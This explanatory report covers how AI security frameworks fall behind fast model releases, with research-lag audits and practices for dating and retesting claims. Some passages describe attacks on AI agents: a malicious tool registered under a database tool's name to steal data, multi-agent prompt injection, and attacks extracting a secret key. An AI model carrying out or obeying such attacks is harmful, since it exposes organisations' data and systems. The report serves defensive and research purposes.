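# Keeping security frameworks current as AI and cyber threats change faster than published research

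## Why security guidance for AI goes out of date

A security framework is an organised set of threats, defences or rules that organisations use to decide how to protect their systems. Government agencies, standards bodies and companies publish these frameworks, basing them on reports of past attacks, tests of defences, and studies of what attackers could do with the tools available at the time. AI makes this evidence go out of date sooner, because developers release new models every few months and researchers often need longer than that to test a model and publish the results.

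A security manager setting policy in December 2026 on defending a factory network against AI agents (AI models that use software tools and work through long tasks by themselves) might find *AI-Driven Problem Solving for Cyber-Physical Systems Security* in a journal search. It reports that "current agents" succeed only 21 percent of the time when they try to break into complex test systems without human help. The number comes from AutoPenBench, a benchmark that Gioacchini and colleagues introduced in 2024, so it can only describe models from 2024 or earlier. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) covers VulnBot, a later system with high completion rates on the same benchmark. In early December 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, two OpenAI models took over a simulated, well-defended company network in every completed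 run of a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and the result does not show that the models could evade a capable security team. The 21 percent figure may well have been right in 2024, but it no longer describes current agents, and a policy based on it would be designed for a different threat.

### Four kinds of framework

Catalogues of attack techniques give each method of attack its own identifier, so that two organisations can tell whether they have met the same one. MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains ATT&CK for attacks on computer systems in general and ATLAS for attacks on AI systems. According to *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025), one limitation of ATLAS is that it relies on documented attacks and does not cover possible future ones. This keeps speculation out of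 ATLAS, but it also means that ATLAS is always slightly behind the attackers.

Security catalogues list controls, which are individual safeguards that defenders should put in place, such as a requirement to log access. One widely used catalogue is Special Publication 800-53 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Organisations choose controls, implement them and then audit the result. Catalogues change slowly partly because every edit makes work for organisations that have already complied.

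Unlike catalogues, laws and regulations are binding. The EU's AI Act has an article on the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of AI systems, and its NIS2 directive requires "essential" and "important" entities to manage cyber risk and report incidents. Amending either one requires action by a legislature.

AI developers publish their own safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In these, a company states how it will test its models and what protection it will add as they grow more capable. The company can change its framework very quickly because it writes the rules it has to follow, but for the same reason outsiders have little say in the changes.

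These kinds of guidance depend on one another. Chang and colleagues want control catalogues to map safeguards to every attack technique, and they offer their own list of techniques as an aid to the risk management that the AI Act requires. An outdated technique can therefore lead to an outdated control, which an organisation can then use as evidence of legal compliance.

### Timescales that do not match

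Of the changes that make security guidance out of date, model releases happen fastest. ChatGPT ran on GPT-5.2 when Axios published *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* in February 2026. By the start of December, the UK institute had tested GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers had combined red-teaming software, which is meant for authorised attacks that test an organisation's own defences, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones. The tool getting most attention was Artex, reportedly behind a compromise of the European Commission the month before. The NCSC named five more and added that "different tools come and go". A framework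 that listed such tools by name would need editing whenever they changed.

Research on AI is published more slowly than the models change. An Oxford study of health advice from chatbots, which Axios used as its example, tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, but ChatGPT users had long since moved on to newer models by the time it was published. Mark Finlayson, a computer scientist at Florida International University, told Axios that new AI research can have "a very short shelf life". Other papers have found similar delays. In a small set of journal articles, *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) found a median of 395 days between the release of the newest model tested and the study's publication. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) found that the typical paper tests models weaker than the most capable ones of the time.

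Framework revision is usually the slowest of all. The control catalogues that a researcher could cite in October 2026 included the fifth revision of SP 800-53, from 2020, and NIST's guide to industrial systems, from 2023. NIST narrows the gap by issuing small releases between full revisions. Threat assessments are updated faster than control catalogues. Security on Screen's *UK critical systems at increased risk from ‘digital divide’* records that the NCSC published one on AI in January 2024. The NCSC then published another looking to 2027 and, in November 2026, a third, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, looking to 2028. Even officials expect laws to lag. In a speech covered in CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*, Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, assumed that regulation will trail the technology and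 asked developers not to wait until they are compelled to act.

These delays add up because each step waits for the one before it. Suppose a journal article appears 13 months after the release of the newest model it tested, a framework's editors use it in an edition published a year later, and an organisation takes six months to implement that edition. The organisation is then relying on evidence about a model released 31 months earlier. In December 2026, that would be a model from May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o. The 12-month and six-month delays are invented for illustration, and 12 months is a low estimate for a catalogue that is fully revised only every few years.

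### Three changes that make guidance stale

Sources disagree about how much damage the delay does. Chang and colleagues write that "security measures become obsolete before implementation". The NCSC says that AI "does not make established cyber security controls obsolete", and that best practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. Both can be partly right, because three different changes are happening and they make different parts of a framework outdated.

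The most visible reason guidance goes out of date is that AI capabilities change. *Big Enough to Break Out* (Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues, 2026) compared two generations of PentestGPT, a system that uses AI models to carry out penetration tests (authorised break-ins). The older version used the open model Kimi K2.5, with a person typing in the commands it proposed. It never finished two of the three target machines, though it completed about half the steps on them. The newer version ran by itself on Claude Opus 4.8 and solved all three. Lovelace and colleagues don't attribute the improvement to any one cause, because the model, the surrounding software, the degree of autonomy and the memory design all changed together, and public walkthroughs of the targets may have been in the training data. What a model can do depends on the whole set-up, including access. The provider's restrictions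 on risky cyber work interrupted some early runs until the team obtained special approval. A statement about AI capability can therefore go out of date without a new model, when somebody writes better software around an old one.

Attackers can also change their habits while the best models stay the same, as happened in the autumn attacks in Britain. According to the NCSC, the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and their tools gave them no capability that a typical attacker lacked before. But their attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent. Attackers can now find in minutes a forgotten password or key that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

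A defence can become less accurate when attackers switch to a different AI model, even one that is no better. Gutierrez, Villegas-Ch and Govea (2026), in *Cross-model evaluation of phishing detectors against LLM-generated emails*, trained detectors to tell AI-written phishing emails from human-written ones by their style. When the AI-written emails came from a different model than the one used in training, the detectors' F1 score (which falls with both false alarms and misses) dropped by 28 percentage points. The detectors still ranked the emails well, but the cut-off score for flagging them was wrong, and resetting it with a small labelled sample reduced the loss to 4 points. The 28-point drop does not measure how much phishing reaches inboxes, because the detectors only judged whether AI or a person wrote each phishing email.

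Frameworks also have real gaps in their coverage of the systems being defended. Chang and colleagues describe an attacker who registers a malicious tool under the same name as a company's legitimate database tool, but with higher priority. When an AI agent tries to call the database, it reaches the attacker's tool and hands over the data. This attack does not exist against a chatbot that cannot use tools, so people writing frameworks in the chatbot years would have had no reason to list it. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the NCSC issued interim advice in August 2026 on human oversight, isolation, access controls, monitoring and the ability to halt an agent quickly, while it works on something more formal.

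The NCSC seems to have the stronger argument about basic controls, and Cisco about AI agents. But the basic controls still need a shorter deadline for fixing vulnerabilities. After the institute's December test, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, listed steps such as taking systems off the internet when they don't need to be there and dealing with vulnerabilities "within hours, not days". He said the urgency was new, although the advice was not.

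### Two meanings of "adaptive"

The word "adaptive" can be confusing here because it also describes defence software that adjusts itself. *Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes such software for industrial control systems, the computers that run factory machinery. The software estimates how likely it is that an attacker has got in, updates the estimate with each odd login or command, and uses a policy learned in simulation to propose a response, such as recording remote sessions or demanding a second login step. A separate safety layer blocks any proposal that breaks a fixed rule, and people must approve the drastic ones. In 1,000 simulated attacks on an imaginary plant with 74 devices, attackers reached the machinery in 3.3 percent of runs, compared with 24.7 percent with fixed defences and 7.1 percent with simple trigger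 rules. Nobody has yet shown this on a real plant. The software also chooses only from a catalogue of permitted actions that people write in advance, which goes out of date like any other document. This report is about how people keep such documents current by revising them for reasons they can state.

### When is a framework "living"?

Cisco's Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework, released in December 2025, is one of many documents that call themselves living, and it is a useful example because Cisco takes the problem seriously. Amy Chang, its lead author, told Axios that her team had found the existing frameworks "insufficient" (*Cisco lays out new framework for securing AI*, 2025). The first release sorts attacks on AI systems into 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques, and adds 25 categories of harmful content. In the report's comparison with rival frameworks,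 only Cisco's earns a "yes" on all seven dimensions. This result should be treated with some caution, since Cisco chose the dimensions and is fitting one of its own products to the framework.

Chang and colleagues made a choice worth copying when they left procedures, the exact scripts and payloads that attackers use, out of their catalogue because these change too fast to be worth recording. The catalogue covers objectives and techniques, which last longer. They also tell organisations to treat the whole work as "a living framework" and promise updates as new threats emerge or theoretical ones become real.

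A promise of updates is easy to make and hard to check. The following working test is this reference's own and comes from no standards body. A framework counts as living if it has

1. an owner, meaning a named body that answers for its content;
2. a source of new evidence, such as incident reports or repeated tests, that keeps arriving after publication;
3. stated reasons for revision, so that readers can see what leads to a change;
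4. numbered releases, so that two people can establish whether they are using the same text;
5. a way to retire old parts, without which a catalogue only grows.

Cisco's framework has a clear owner. Its sources of evidence are the company's own research, its red teaming and the attacks it observes, but there is no stated routine for incorporating that evidence. It gives reasons for revision in general terms. It falls short on releases and retirement because the report has no numbering scheme for versions and no rule for removing entries. In July 2026, the text of the public page, Cisco's *Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework*, included a promise of regular updates but no version number or list of changes.

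The missing release numbers already matter within the first report. Its main text uses the identifier AITech-1.3 for multi-agent prompt injection (planting instructions that spread between cooperating AI agents), but its appendix uses it for goal manipulation. OB-005 is "System Manipulation" in one place and "Persistence" in the other. These inconsistencies are probably left over from an earlier draft, but a security team that has tagged a year of incidents with AITech-1.3 has no release number to show which meaning it used.

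## Measuring how far published research trails current models

Model age is the simplest measure of how out of date a study is. It is the time between the release of the newest model the study tested and the appearance of the study, so calculating it takes only two dates. But a developer can release its best model and a small, cheap one on the same day, and model age doesn't distinguish between them. The alternative is to measure how much weaker the tested model was than the frontier, meaning the most capable models available at the time. That requires a common scale for all models and the date of the tests, and most papers don't give that date.

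The large audits that use these measures cover medicine, law, coding, education and science, but none treats security as a separate field. An audit of security research examined whether papers identify their models and how far they generalise, but it did not measure the models' age. Anyone who maintains a security framework therefore has to use some figures from other fields.

### The capability index

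Gringras and Salahshoor measured the distance with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI builds from scores on many benchmarks. Two models are rarely tested on exactly the same benchmarks, so a plain average would favor whichever model was tested on easier ones. Epoch therefore uses item-response theory, a method from educational testing. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the model's ability minus the benchmark's difficulty, and Epoch estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from all the scores. A benchmark's estimated difficulty is higher if able models do badly on it, and doing well on difficult benchmarks raises a model's estimated ability. When a model has several scores on one benchmark, for instance with different amounts of reasoning, Epoch keeps the highest.

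Only differences between Epoch's scores are meaningful, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Gringras and Salahshoor compared four pairs of models one major generation apart and found an average difference of about 12 points. The frontier rose by about 12.5 points a year between March 2023 and April 2026, so a generation is roughly a year of progress.

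Epoch's index combines benchmarks in coding, mathematics, agentic tasks, knowledge and writing into a single number, so a gap of ten points could correspond to a large or a small difference in hacking ability. Across 53 models, however, the index has a correlation of 0.93 with another general measure, the ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers.

### The largest audit

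Gringras and Salahshoor searched OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly work, for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 with terms such as "LLM" or "ChatGPT", and found 112,303 records. They then used a DeepSeek model to screen the titles and abstracts, keeping the 18,574 papers that tested at least one named AI model on a practical task and reported a number. For 12,668 of these papers, they were able to subtract the index score of the most capable model tested from that of the best model available on the date of the tests.

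The median gap was 10.45 points, or a little under one generation. It grew by 4.07 points with each year of publication. These figures understate the gap for many papers, because a study that ran most of its tests on a weak model and added a strong one for comparison is scored on the strong one. About 17 percent of papers had tested the best model available and so had no gap. The median gap was 12.63 points for journal papers and 2.91 for preprints, which researchers post online without waiting for peer review.

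The weakest part of the calculation is its treatment of the 1,897 papers, out of 12,668, in which the best model is identified only as "ChatGPT". Gringras and Salahshoor counted it as GPT-3.5 Turbo from June 2023. They could check 189 of these papers against the full text, and found that the assumption had made the gap too large in 119 and made no difference in the other 70. If "ChatGPT" instead always means the best model that any ChatGPT subscriber could use at the time, the median gap for all papers falls to 2.21 points. That figure is surely too low, since many researchers used the free version. Dropping every paper that mentions an unspecified ChatGPT gives a median of 7.49 points. The typical paper probably tested a model between half a generation and a full generation behind.

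The audit also estimates that 52.5 percent of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" or language models in general when the study tested particular ones. The DeepSeek model flagged about 42 percent, but Gringras and Salahshoor corrected that figure because, in a sample of 231 abstracts, the model had missed around a quarter of those that human coders marked. The estimate would be 50.2 percent using one coder's labels and 58.6 percent using the other's. The odds of such a general claim rose by about 23 percent a year. This matters as much as the gap does for someone looking for evidence to put in a framework, because a reader who sees only the abstract cannot tell whether "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis" describes one small model with its reasoning switched off.

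### Why papers with a test date show a smaller gap

Among the 746 papers that give a test date and whose models have an index score, the median gap is 3.52 points. At first sight, this suggests the headline figure is three times too large.

The difference starts with an assumption. Only 18.4 percent of the papers with accessible full text give a test date. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that the tests took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. They then repeated the calculation with other delays:

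| Assumed delay from test to publication | Median gap (index points) | Growth per year (index points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 14.84 | 6.03 |
| 90 days | 12.63 | 5.12 |
| 180 days | 10.45 | 4.07 |
| 270 days | 7.74 | 3.07 |
| 365 days | 3.83 | 1.83 |

Assuming a longer delay between testing and publication means comparing the tested models with an older, weaker best model, which narrows the gap. A one-year delay gives a gap of 3.83 points, close to the 3.52 for papers with a stated date. Researchers may therefore typically run their tests much earlier than 180 days before publication. The papers with dates may also be unrepresentative, because they come from the quarter of the collection with accessible full text. That quarter leans towards medicine and towards 2023 and 2024, and papers published in 2024 had a median gap of only 2.21 points. Both explanations are probably true to some extent,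 and the audit cannot separate them.

Both explanations are bad news for a reader. A small gap on the day of testing means the researchers chose a reasonably current model, but if publication took another year, the frontier advanced by about 12 more points before anyone could use the result. The first row of the table is the most useful for a framework because it dates the tests to the day of publication, which gives roughly the gap on the day the paper appeared. By that measure, the typical paper was already more than a generation behind.

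### A worked example

A hypothetical paper published on 28 February 2026 reports how well Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet find flaws in web applications but gives no test date.

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newer of the two models, on 24 February 2025, so the model age is 369 days. The distance from the frontier is measured against the best model available 180 days before publication, on 1 September 2025. That was GPT-5, released a few weeks earlier, with a score of 150. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a score of 142, so the paper is 8 points behind, or about two-thirds of a generation.

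If the paper's main conclusion rested on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 130, the gap that matters would be 20 points, but the audit's rule would still record 8. If the paper instead mentioned that the tests were run in March 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was a few weeks old and GPT-5 did not exist, the recorded gap would shrink. The model age would still be 369 days, and the paper would be no more useful to its readers.

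Both measures also leave out the time that passes after publication. Someone who reads this paper on 5 December 2026 is relying on a model that came out 649 days earlier.

### Model age in two other audits

Iacono's audit, *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, measures the lag by model age alone. Iacono chose 40 records that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026 to cover as many kinds of task and outlet as possible. The median model age was 281 days, with a range of 11 to 939. The median for the 14 preprints was 56 days, compared with the 395 days already mentioned for journal articles. In 35 of the 40 records, at least one of the tested model families already had a public successor when the work appeared. Only seven records identified a model precisely enough to determine which build the researchers had used.

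A much larger study followed in September. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, collected 11,628 records from PubMed, the main index of medical literature, and could calculate a lag for 5,775 of them. The mean lag rose from 1.33 quarters (four months) in the first quarter of 2023 to 6.08 quarters (about eighteen months) in the second quarter of 2026.

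Some of that rise was inevitable. When a developer stops updating a model family, studies that name it fall one quarter further behind each quarter, even if researchers' habits stay the same. Bin Tareaf and colleagues therefore calculated how the lag would have changed if medical researchers had kept to their 2023 mix of model families. It would have grown by 0.753 quarters per quarter (less than one because some of those families did get new releases) and reached 10.92 quarters by mid-2026. The actual growth was 0.329 quarters per quarter, 44 percent of the expected rate, so researchers' moves to newer models offset the other 56 percent.

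Medical researchers did update their choice of models, but at a little over half the pace needed to keep the lag from growing. Leaving out old systems such as BERT and GPT-3 lowers the growth in the lag only slightly, from 0.329 to 0.299 quarters per quarter. These figures may understate the growth, because when a paper named only a family, such as GPT-4, the main calculation seems to have assumed a recent release in that family. Assuming the earliest release instead roughly doubles the growth, to 0.673 quarters per quarter.

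### What causes the lag

Peer review is an obvious possible cause of the lag. In the first version of their large audit, from May 2026, Gringras and Salahshoor reported a median gap of 10.85 points and attributed about 3 of those points to the time between submission and publication. They attributed the rest to cost and access, the choice of weaker models, and reporting habits. Readers of that version could have concluded that faster journals would close about a quarter of the gap.

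The September version no longer includes the split. The other figures changed only a little. The median gap went from 10.85 to 10.45 points, and the share of abstracts with general claims stayed at 52.5 percent. But Gringras and Salahshoor now write that subtracting a publication delay from the median gap does not give the part due to peer review, because their data compare different papers from different years, and changing the assumed delay also changes which papers they can include. The old calculation also counted the wait for publication twice. It subtracted 3 points for that wait from the 10-point gap, which already excludes most of it because it compares models on the assumed date of the tests, 180 days before publication.

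Bin Tareaf and colleagues play down slow publication for a different reason. They conclude that the lag comes from which models researchers choose and that careful work does not have to be out of date. In medicine, randomised trials tested models 4.62 quarters older than those in other empirical studies from the same time. Among studies of model families that were still getting updates, the difference was only 0.02 quarters. The trials stood out because 62 percent of them had tested a discontinued family, compared with 16 percent of preprints.

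That conclusion is stronger than the evidence for it. A team that began enrolling patients in 2023 with the version of ChatGPT then available, and published in 2026, would be counted as having tested a discontinued family, even though it chose a current model. Within updated families, the lag can be understated. GPT-4 first came out in March 2023, yet papers naming it have a median lag of one quarter, which is only possible if they are credited with later releases. A slow trial of the original GPT-4 would therefore look almost as current as a quick preprint. This comparison also includes only 22 trials.

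Unreviewed preprints give better evidence that the choice of models matters. Three preprints in Iacono's collection went online on 15 July 2026, when the newest models they covered were between 455 and 722 days old. Journal review had not delayed them, although the research itself may have taken a long time. Three hand-picked papers cannot show how common this is, but they show that faster publication would not be enough to keep research current. The time between acceptance and publication also explains little of the lag. Another record in the collection was published three days after acceptance, and its newest model was still about 287 days old.

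Money and access are plausible causes of this lag, but nobody in these audits has measured their effect. Testing a frontier model with tools and long reasoning costs far more than typing questions into a free chatbot, and Gringras and Salahshoor warn that research grants without a budget for model access may limit independent academics to testing free models.

The index does not capture the additional gap created by how researchers run a model. Poor elicitation, meaning the choice of prompts, tools, reasoning settings and computing budget used to draw out what a model can do, can make a strong model perform like a much weaker one. Because Epoch keeps each model's highest score, a paper that tested a frontier model with reasoning switched off still has a measured gap of zero. Readers usually cannot correct for this, because only 21.2 percent of the full papers that tested a model capable of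 extended reasoning disclosed whether it was on.

### Security research

All these calculations depend on knowing which model a study tested. Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) found in *Chasing Shadows* that this is often impossible in security research. They reviewed all 72 papers centered on language models from eight leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. Two researchers independently checked each paper for nine methodological pitfalls, settled their differences, and found at least one pitfall in every paper.

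The most common of the nine pitfalls was failing to say exactly which model the authors had used. It affected 73.6 percent of the papers throughout and a further 12.5 percent in part, and none of them discussed it. In 47.2 percent of the papers, the authors applied findings from particular models to others they had not tested, at least in part of the paper. This is close to the 52.5 percent of general abstracts in the larger audit, although the two teams counted different things. Across all nine pitfalls, authors acknowledged the problem in 15.7 percent of cases.

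Evertz and colleagues then ran experiments to see whether the missing details matter. In one, each model held a secret key and faced 1,000 attempts to extract it, using 16 kinds of attack. The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo revealed the key in 4.63 percent of attempts, compared with 16.11 percent for the January 2024 version. A framework entry based on a paper that reported only "GPT-3.5 Turbo" could therefore have been reassuring or worrying, depending on which version was tested.

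In another experiment, Evertz and colleagues repeated a published method for detecting hateful posts that was described only as using GPT-4. The method caught 82 percent of the hateful posts with a version from June 2023, 41 percent with one from January 2024, and 62 percent with GPT-4.1 from April 2025. This comparison is a little less clean than the secret-key game, because OpenAI sold the two later models under separate names. It still shows that performance doesn't always rise or fall steadily as models get newer. Evertz and colleagues think better prompts would probably recover some of the loss.

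Quantization adds further confusion for open models. It stores a model's internal numbers with less precision so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. In the secret-key game, the attacks worked 18 percent of the time against one distributor's uncompressed copy of CodeLlama, a small model for programming, and 70 percent of the time against its most compressed version. But a compressed Llama 2 from the same distributor resisted the attacks slightly better than the original. Copies with the same nominal compression could also differ. At 4 bits, the attacks worked 15 percent of the time against one distributor's CodeLlama and 58 percent of the time against another's.

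Some of the pitfalls make both old and new models look better or worse than they are. When Evertz and colleagues let a fifth of the test data leak into a model's training, its F1 score for finding software vulnerabilities rose by 0.08 to 0.11. They found that about 49 percent of vulnerable functions in the data are longer than 512 tokens (word fragments), so a model limited to that length can process only part of each one. Repeating a study that has leaked data with a newer model would carry over the leak, and a newer model that accepts longer inputs might score higher for that reason alone.

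The review's papers are themselves from 2023 and 2024, and security researchers may have become more careful since then. There is some sign of this in medicine. Among medical papers that name a model family, the share that also specify the version rose from 38.4 percent in 2023 to 73.5 percent in 2026, according to Bin Tareaf and colleagues.

### Does the lag matter?

Gringras and Salahshoor point out that a study of an old model can still be right. They reran none of the studies in their audit, so the 10-point gap doesn't measure how many conclusions a newer model would overturn. They did check whether negative findings about AI might result from using weaker models, but overall they found no clear difference between the models in negative and positive papers. A framework's owner therefore has no reason to discount "AI cannot do this" papers as a group more heavily than "AI can" papers of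 the same age. Owners can use the audits to identify old evidence, but deciding what it still supports requires judging each claim and sometimes running a new test.

A second objection concerns the samples. Iacono's 40 records came from AI-assisted searches with no fixed search terms, and one person chose and coded them. All 40 tested an OpenAI model. The 281-day figure therefore describes only those records, and Iacono does not present it as an estimate for the whole literature. The objection applies less to Gringras and Salahshoor's large audit, but in the two subject areas they checked, their search found about 60 percent of the relevant papers, and the ones it missed seem to have been slightly further behind. Evertz and colleagues included every relevant paper from their eight conferences, so their percentages are reliable for top-tier security research in those two years but do not cover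 lesser venues.

The audits agree much more on the direction of the lag than on its size. In all three audits that measured lag, preprints were more current than journal articles or trials, and both audits that tracked lag over time found it growing. The capability gap also stays positive when Gringras and Salahshoor replace Epoch's index with Chatbot Arena ratings or a third index. These findings justify checking model age before citing a study in a framework, but they don't justify a rule such as "discount every journal article by a year", particularly in security, where nobody has measured the typical model age.

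The strongest objection to using frontier models as the yardstick is that most organisations don't use them. A hospital or a factory may run a cheap model from last year, and its security team needs studies of that model. Gringras and Salahshoor anticipated this objection. They planned to repeat their analysis against the best model costing no more than ten times as much as the cheapest basic one, but didn't because they lacked the historical prices. The typical gap against models that people can afford is therefore unknown, and it may be much smaller than 10 points.

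How much this weakens the case for updating depends on whose model the framework covers. For advice on protecting an organisation's own AI systems, the right comparison is with the version it runs, including any compression. Attackers can choose their models, and those behind the autumn attacks in Britain used both cheap open models and better ones, so a framework that estimates what attackers can do has to keep up with both.

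## Deciding which findings still apply and retesting them

A study of an old AI model can contain one finding that is out of date and another that will hold for years. If a framework's owner discards the whole study because of its age, the lasting finding is lost too. In *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, Iacono therefore proposes judging each claim separately. Iacono distinguishes model age, which applies to a whole paper, from claim currency, which is how far the evidence still supports a single conclusion after models, tools or access have changed.

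Whether a claim goes out of date often depends on its wording. The claim that "large language models" score 68 percent on a test can become false with the next release, because the group of products it describes keeps changing. A claim that names the model and date, such as "GPT-4o scored 68 percent in September 2024", stays true, provided the experiment was sound.

Days since release are also only one measure of distance. Iacono adds generational distance (how many releases have followed, and how big they were) and system distance (changes in everything around the model, such as search, memory, tools and reasoning settings). Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate how much the set-up could matter. They started with a published score of 80.8 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and estimated that nine downgrades, including a weaker model, no tools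 and simpler supporting software, would reduce it to 9.9 percent. The estimate is rough because they interpolated six of the nine steps from other tests, and each of the three measured steps also changed the model.

### Four types of claim

Iacono sorts claims into four types. The security examples in this table are invented, and the rest follows Iacono.

| Type of claim | Security example | How fast it is likely to age | Minimum action |
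|---|---|---|---|
| Current capability or ranking | "AI agents complete a fifth of these break-ins" | Fast, after a major new model or a change in the test set-up | Give the exact model and date; retest if the conclusion may change |
| Behaviour of a deployed system | "This assistant refuses to write attack code" | Fast, whenever the provider changes the product, access or policy | Record the full configuration and decide which changes call for another look |
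| Error patterns and mechanisms | "Agents obey instructions hidden in web pages" | Varies; the pattern may outlast the score | Retest typical failures and borderline cases |
| Effects on people and institutions | "Staff approve an agent's requests without reading them" | Often slowly | Keep the model details and check whether the effect depends on them |

Claims about what AI can do are the most likely to go out of date. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o solved 33.2 percent of the real software problems in SWE-bench Verified and that GPT-5 solved 74.9 percent. The test setup also changed, so the new model may not account for all of the improvement, but a framework that said AI fails at most real software problems would have needed to be revised to say that it solves most of them.

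Reiter, in *Comparing performance of LLMs is not very interesting*, reaches a similar ordering from experience with language-technology research. Reiter expects claims based on scores to last a few months, and thinks finding a problem that several models share is worth much more than ranking them. One example is the Oxford study of health advice mentioned earlier. People who used GPT-4o named a relevant medical condition 42 to 54 percent of the time, compared with 55 to 67 percent for people without a chatbot. All three models did much better when the researchers gave them the medical scenario directly. The GPT-4o percentages are specific to that model, but later models could easily have the same difficulty getting the right information out of a patient, which is familiar to any doctor.

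Reiter adds that a shared failure may point to a fundamental limit of the technology. It may also be temporary, because models released in the same year have similar training and similar weaknesses, and the next generation can lose a weakness that all of them had. Mechanisms therefore need retests as well, though less often.

Nobody has validated the four types. Iacono derived them from the 40-record audit and left open whether different reviewers would sort the same claims the same way. A framework's owner can test this with little effort by having two people separately classify the same 30 entries from the framework. If the two classifiers often disagree, the definitions need revising. Until someone runs a larger study, the types are useful for deciding what to check first, but they can't justify automatic expiry dates.

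### Six practices for keeping claims current

Iacono turns the distinction into six practices for authors.

1. Classify the central claim. Authors state whether they are making a dated observation, a claim about current capability, a claim about a product in use, or a finding about people that they expect to outlast one generation of models. The answer determines how much updating the claim needs.
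2. Publish the "Model Facts". These include the exact model, how the researchers reached it, the dates of the tests, the standing instructions given to the model, its reasoning effort, its tools and the number of repetitions. "ChatGPT" is not enough.
3. Add a frontier note when a journal accepts the paper. Authors list the relevant releases and system changes since they stopped collecting data, and explain which conclusions these might affect. They can do this even when nobody is able to rerun the tests.
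4. Choose cases in advance for a sentinel retest, if the claim is both important and likely to change.
5. Leave the original analysis intact and publish any retest as a dated supplement or a new version.
6. Set a trigger for the next review, and report results with their model, date and configuration.

A framework's owner can do much of this even when the researchers did none of it. For each entry that relies on AI evidence, the owner can add a line listing the newest model tested, the test date, the type of claim, the date of the last check and the event that will prompt the next check.

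Iacono applied the practices to the audit itself, which GPT-5.6 Sol Pro had helped to produce. Data collection stopped on 17 July 2026. Ten days later, Iacono added a note that Google had released two more models and that no retest was needed, because the counts depend on the 40 records and not on any model's ability. The next review is due by 17 July 2027. But Iacono could not name the exact build of GPT-5.6, because ChatGPT doesn't show it, and had not logged the session times or the cost. Anyone who records these details only after the work is done will probably leave similar gaps.

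### The VERSIO-AI checklist

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a more detailed version of the second practice. Their checklist, VERSIO-AI, has 13 items in four blocks:

- identification: the exact model version, the provider and means of access, and the dates of the tests;
- context: why the researchers chose that tier of model, whether they claim to describe the frontier or only a typical deployed system, and what they compared the model with;
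- configuration: whether reasoning was on, how much of it the model could use, its tools, the software around it and the prompting strategy;
- evaluation: the sampling settings and number of runs, and whether the conclusions match the evidence.

The exact version, the declared scope and the reasoning mode form a "Core 3" among these items. Reporting them would add about two sentences to a typical paper. Under the proposal, a journal would reject without review any paper that failed one of the three. A study of GPT-5.4 mini would fail on scope if it claimed to describe the frontier, but not if it claimed to describe a deployed system.

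The rejection rule is still unsettled. The separate specification and the journal template require the model version and the test date instead, and Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that they have not reconciled the two sets of requirements. They also opened version 1.2 to 60 days of comments and expect to revise the items on scope and sampling. A security framework can require all four facts now, since a reader needs the test date to know which newer models to look for.

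A framework that required papers to meet the full checklist would have almost nothing to cite. Of the 3,052 papers whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor could check, 36 disclosed every configuration detail that applied to them. Most papers (71.9 percent) described their prompting strategy, but only 5.6 percent of those testing a model that could use tools disclosed whether it had any. The checklist works better as a way to grade evidence. An entry based on a paper that doesn't specify the model version can stay in a framework as a warning that an attack is possible, but the entry should omit the attack's success rate.

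### Running a sentinel retest

Iacono regards a full rerun after every release as expensive, disruptive and often unnecessary. A sentinel retest covers only the cases most likely to change the conclusion, including cases near a threshold, difficult cases, important types of failure and cases where a mistake would be dangerous. There is no standard percentage to retest, so whoever designs the retest has to justify its size by the task and the stakes.

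Suppose a framework claims that agents cannot move from one machine to the next without human help, citing a 2025 study in which an agent completed 30 of 100 simulated break-ins. Most of the 30 successes involved a single machine, so they have little bearing on that claim. The useful cases to retest are among the 70 failures, particularly those where the agent took over the first machine and then got stuck. The retest should also include a few of the old successes. If a newer and generally stronger model fails at those, the most likely explanation is a fault in the test set-up.

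The owner should choose the cases before seeing the new model's results, because choosing afterwards makes it easy to get the answer one prefers. If the cases are deliberately hard, the score on the subset can't be compared with the original 30 percent, so the fair comparison is case by case. Even then, some near-misses would become successes if the old model were run again, because a model's behavior varies between runs. Running both models several times on the same cases shows how much of the change is due to chance.

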